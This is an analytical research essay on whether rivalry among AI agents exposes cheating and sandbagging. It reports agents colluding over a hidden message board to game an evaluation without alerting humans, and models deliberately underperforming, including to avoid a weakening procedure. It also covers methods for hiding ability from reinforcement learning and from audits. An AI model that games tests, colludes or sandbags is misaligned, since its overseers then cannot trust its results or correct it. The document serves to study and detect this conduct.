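The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can cheat together on a large scale without competing for credit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had used an unauthorized message board to share ways to cheat. Many had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and one justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and "peers doing it". Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only one that declined to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Some saw no way to reach one, some thought it was not their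 job, and some appealed to the message board instead. Anderson points out that agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have seen it. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker safeguards against hacking.

### Which rules produce reporters

In DeepMind's run, 24 agents reported the cheating even though they gained nothing by it, which suggests their honesty came from training rather than rivalry. Competition may have helped some of them notice the cheating, since an agent whose problem suddenly closes has a reason to inspect the winning proof. But losing problems this way also persuaded other agents to cheat. Competition can give agents a reason to look for fraud, but the rules for awarding credit determine whether they gain more by reporting it or copying it.

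The agents that reported problems had also been given a way to report them. DeepMind provided a channel for complaints, and Vaid's instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Some of the OpenAI agents thought they had no such option. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differed. Most GPT agents in Vaid's experiments also ignored the option to stop and explain once they had seen a cheat accepted. A channel is also of little use if nobody acts on the reports, and one agent in DeepMind's run gave up and left after reporting the flaw.

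The timing of publication may be the easiest thing for a principal to change. DeepMind's library published each proof as soon as the faulty grader accepted it, so every successful cheat gave other agents an example and seemed to show that cheating was allowed. A principal could instead withhold new work until it passes hidden tests and other agents have had a chance to challenge it. Vaid recommends both hidden tests and warnings before acceptance. The delay would slow honest agents that want to build on each other's results, and hidden tests can also be faulty.

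None of this helps if too few agents check each other's work. In DeepMind's run, 62 of the 100 agents were too busy with their own proofs to notice the cheating. A reward for exposing fraud would have influenced them only if checking others' work was rewarded more than continuing their own. The principal may therefore need to give some agents no problems to solve and reward them only for the false proofs they find.

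## Can rivals reveal an agent that holds back its ability?

A reviewer rewarded for each false proof it finds has nothing to report when another agent could have proved a theorem but didn't. The same is true when an agent writes a correct program that is slower than it could have made it, or lists three real faults in a review after noticing ten. To recognize this sandbagging, the principal has to compare the work with what the agent could have done, which *Propensities Please* (2026) points out may be unknown.

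Rival agents could provide the missing comparison. If one agent does much worse than others of similar ability, the principal has a reason to investigate. Economists developed this remedy for companies and workers, and its main weakness is likely to be worse with AI agents.

### Scoring each agent against its peers

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, considered a regulated monopoly, such as a local water company. The regulator doesn't know how far the company could cut its costs, and the company has little reason to cut them if its price falls with them. Shleifer's solution was to base each company's price on the costs of other identical companies. A company that cuts its own costs then keeps the savings, and in equilibrium every company cuts costs to the efficient level. The method also works for companies that differ, if the regulator can observe the differences.

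Suppose a principal scores five AI agents that can each solve 100 problems. Each agent's score is the number it solves minus the average number solved by the other four. An agent that holds back solves only 60.

| Agents holding back | Score of each agent that holds back | Score of each agent that doesn't | Problems solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | −40 | 10 | 460 |
| 2 | −30 | 20 | 420 |
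| 4 | −10 | 40 | 340 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 300 |

An agent that holds back alone is easy to spot. But if all five hold back equally, every score is zero, just as it would be if they had all done their best, and the principal loses 200 solutions. The scores ignore anything that affects all the agents equally. This is the method's main advantage, because agents don't lose points when the problems are hard, but it also means the scores can't reveal a shared decision to hold back.

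If each agent cares only about its own score, this shared decision to hold back should break down, because an agent gains 40 points by solving all 100 problems, whatever the others do. The decision can last only if the agents care about their combined score, which is always zero, or if something outweighs the 40 points, such as a threat brought on by good work, retaliation by the other agents, or a tendency that all five share.

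### When good work raises the next target

An agent may hold back its ability because good results can lead to harder targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise has to weigh the reward for a good year against the harder targets that will follow.

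Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each problem it solves above its target, and each round's target is the number it solved in the round before. An extra solution adds a point now and removes one in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the net gain is only 0.1 points, so the agent should hold back if the effort of solving the problem outweighs that gain. Moving the target only halfway toward the latest result each round raises the net gain only to 0.18 points.

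A yardstick fixes this by basing each agent's target on its peers' results. An agent's own work then no longer raises its target, so an extra solution is worth the full point again.

There is some evidence that competition discourages people from hiding their ability. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found strong ratchet effects in experiments without competition, meaning that workers held back output to avoid being set higher targets. Competition in the labor market nearly eliminated these effects. But a labor market differs from a ranking of AI agents, because a worker who reveals a talent may get a better offer elsewhere, whereas AI agents rarely choose their principal.

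Good work may lead to a restriction for an AI agent instead of a higher target, as it would have for the model in the first section that underperformed so that it could be deployed. *Propensities Please* tests for similar behavior using data-analysis questions. The researchers tell the model that it has answered 10 correctly, and that models with more than 10 correct answers will undergo a procedure that removes their ability to sabotage research and significantly weakens them. The questions are harmless, so a model that deliberately fails the next one shows it is willing to sandbag when it believes such a threat. A yardstick would not help here if all five agents had received the same warning, since each would have the same reason to fail.

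### Copies of one model, and reviewers that report too little

Comparing five copies of one model is a poor way to tell whether any of them is holding back, because whatever makes one copy hold back will probably affect the rest. Using different models makes a shared shortfall less likely, but the principal then has to know how well each model should do, since a weak result from a small model may be its best.

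Reviewers can hold back too. In the earlier example of 100 pieces of work, the reviewer found 14 of the 20 bad ones. If it reports only 8 while four equally able reviewers report 14 each, its yardstick score is −6. If all five report 8, the principal might conclude that the author has improved. If the principal expects more faults after a productive month, reviewers also have a reason to save some for later. Planted faults and re-checks work better here because they compare a reviewer's reports with the truth, whatever the other reviewers do.

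It is also unclear whether a yardstick would make an agent try harder once its training is over. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and promising money in the prompt had no detectable effect on performance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used writing and translation contests in which the winning entry would pay for some outcome, and reports a gap between what models prefer and how they behave. Information about peers can even be harmful. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), two smaller models did substantially better at a shared task when they could not see the other agents' earnings and error notices. The experiments with threats of elimination showed that telling agents they are competing can change how they argue, but there is less evidence that it brings out hidden ability. A yardstick may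 have to act through training to bring out that ability.

### Losing on purpose in training

The form of reinforcement learning that Wells and colleagues used already contains a yardstick, because it scores each attempt at a problem against the group's average. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploration Hacking* that if all the attempts earn the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the reward. This matches the bottom row of the table above, with attempts by one model in place of five agents.

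A model that holds back may still make a good attempt by chance, which training will then reinforce. If 1% of its attempts are good, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one. If only one attempt in 100,000 is good, fewer than one group in 10,000 will. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* warns that a model with hidden aims could keep its performance low by making good attempts this rare, because training can only reinforce behavior that occurs during training.

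Jang and colleagues tested this by training models to hold back on certain tasks, then trying to recover the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked on models with weaker training to hold back but failed on some with stronger training. In one coding experiment, the original model passed about 65% of tests, while the altered model passed about 20% in the situations where it held back. Reinforcement learning left the 20% pass rate almost unchanged, although the model still performed normally elsewhere. Showing the model good solutions restored its ability within about 100 training steps, because it no longer had to produce good attempts itself.

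Jang and colleagues also looked for this behavior in leading models that nobody had trained to hold back. When they had enough information about their training, some models reasoned explicitly about limiting what they explored. They could reason about this strategy but were less inclined to carry it out.

Debate has the same weakness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training has made a system honest enough to do AI research. The developer's argument fails if a debater deliberately underperforms in training, for example by never using a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Such a debater loses some debates it could have won, but nothing in training reveals what it would have said. In a league, an agent that lost on purpose would also seem too weak to be worth playing,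 so the others would seldom meet it.

Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out an author that holds back its ability, but one of their early ideas is for the developer to freeze the author and keep training its rival, the reviewer, against it. If the author's reward doesn't fall much, this is evidence that the author was already playing as well as it could. AlphaStar's main exploiters did a similar job. But in this safety case a single model learns both roles, so the reviewer may avoid the same arguments as the author, and the author's reward would then stay high even though it was holding back. A fall in the reward would be ambiguous too, since an author that hadn't finished learning would also start to lose.

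A rival with a better idea can expose a model that is holding back only if the judge can see that the idea is better. In *the no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis*, Carlsmith imagines a model that could produce excellent ideas for AI safety research but withholds them. If people can't tell which ideas will work, they can only train the model to produce ideas that look good. On a checkable task, they can at least see whether training has succeeded. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* likewise predicts that sandbagging will be easy to train away in some fields and nearly hopeless to prevent in others.

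### Audits of models that hold back

The best evidence on detecting sandbagging comes from a contest between human teams. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the researchers confirm what those models could do. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging. The teams had first played a trial game with simpler models.

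| Game | What the blue team could use | Person-hours | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Outputs and prompts | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, first phase | Also the models' internal activity | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, second phase | Also further training of the models | 80 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the final game, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly and judged that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy. In the second phase it caught Cedar but lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagging model. Its score rose to two out of five, still slightly worse than expected from tossing a coin for each model. The scoring rules may have encouraged the team to overstate its confidence, and one team's verdicts on five models are too few to give a reliable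 error rate. Still, the false alarms are a serious warning for anyone who plans to punish suspected sandbagging.

In one false alarm, the red team had made a small honest model look larger than it was. The blue team expected better performance from a model of that apparent size, so it mistook ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

Restoring the hidden ability was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored both sandbagging models' performance on that task. The blue team ran out of time to try this on one of them, Oak, but the researchers confirmed it afterward. The same training also improved some honest models, by 10 percentage points in one case, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. A principal who only wants good work could train every agent on the demonstration without learning which ones had been holding back, but open-ended research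 may have no correct demonstration to use. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag for their own reasons might resist this training better than models that a red team has altered.

Simpler tests have done poorly. Asking a model whether it sandbags can produce false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and a smaller one to 6, while three models from other families made no such errors. Another test comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking an impairment. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and would get 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended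 to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this test can miss them.

### Audits of models with a hidden objective

Auditors have done better at finding hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored it and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four human teams found the objective, but every team examined a model that had one. Taylor and colleagues added honest models to their game partly because a success rate without them doesn't measure false alarms.

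Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI investigators that played the same game. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and running many in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The investigators depended heavily on tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which a rival agent would not normally have. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later built a similar model and found that simple methods using only its outputs failed to uncover the objective (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

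In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring one country's interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which automatically tried many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. On the models trained most effectively to conceal their behavior, the average across all tools was only 22.2%. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, so these figures also leave out the harm from false accusations. One tool meant to make the models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued them.

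None of the 14 behaviors was general underperformance. The closest was withholding information from users who might harm animals, which the investigator found in 60 of 64 runs using only chat. That is encouraging, but general underperformance may not leave a pattern the way withholding particular facts does.

### The missing test of rivalry

No published experiment has tested whether rivalry between AI agents reveals or prevents sandbagging. The investigators in these audits gained nothing at another agent's expense, and the models they examined were not competing with each other.

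In the AISI game, the blue team was not allowed to compare the five models' scores with one another, which is the comparison a yardstick depends on. The researchers set this rule because they wanted to imitate an audit of a single model. The team could compare each model only with a weaker one known to be honest.

Cedar and Oak would have been a good test case, because the red team had made both from the same original model. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on a set of computer-security puzzles. On most tasks, Oak's scores could have shown that Cedar was capable of more. But Cedar was also imitating a weaker model on the security puzzles, so its score there would probably have made Oak's look normal.
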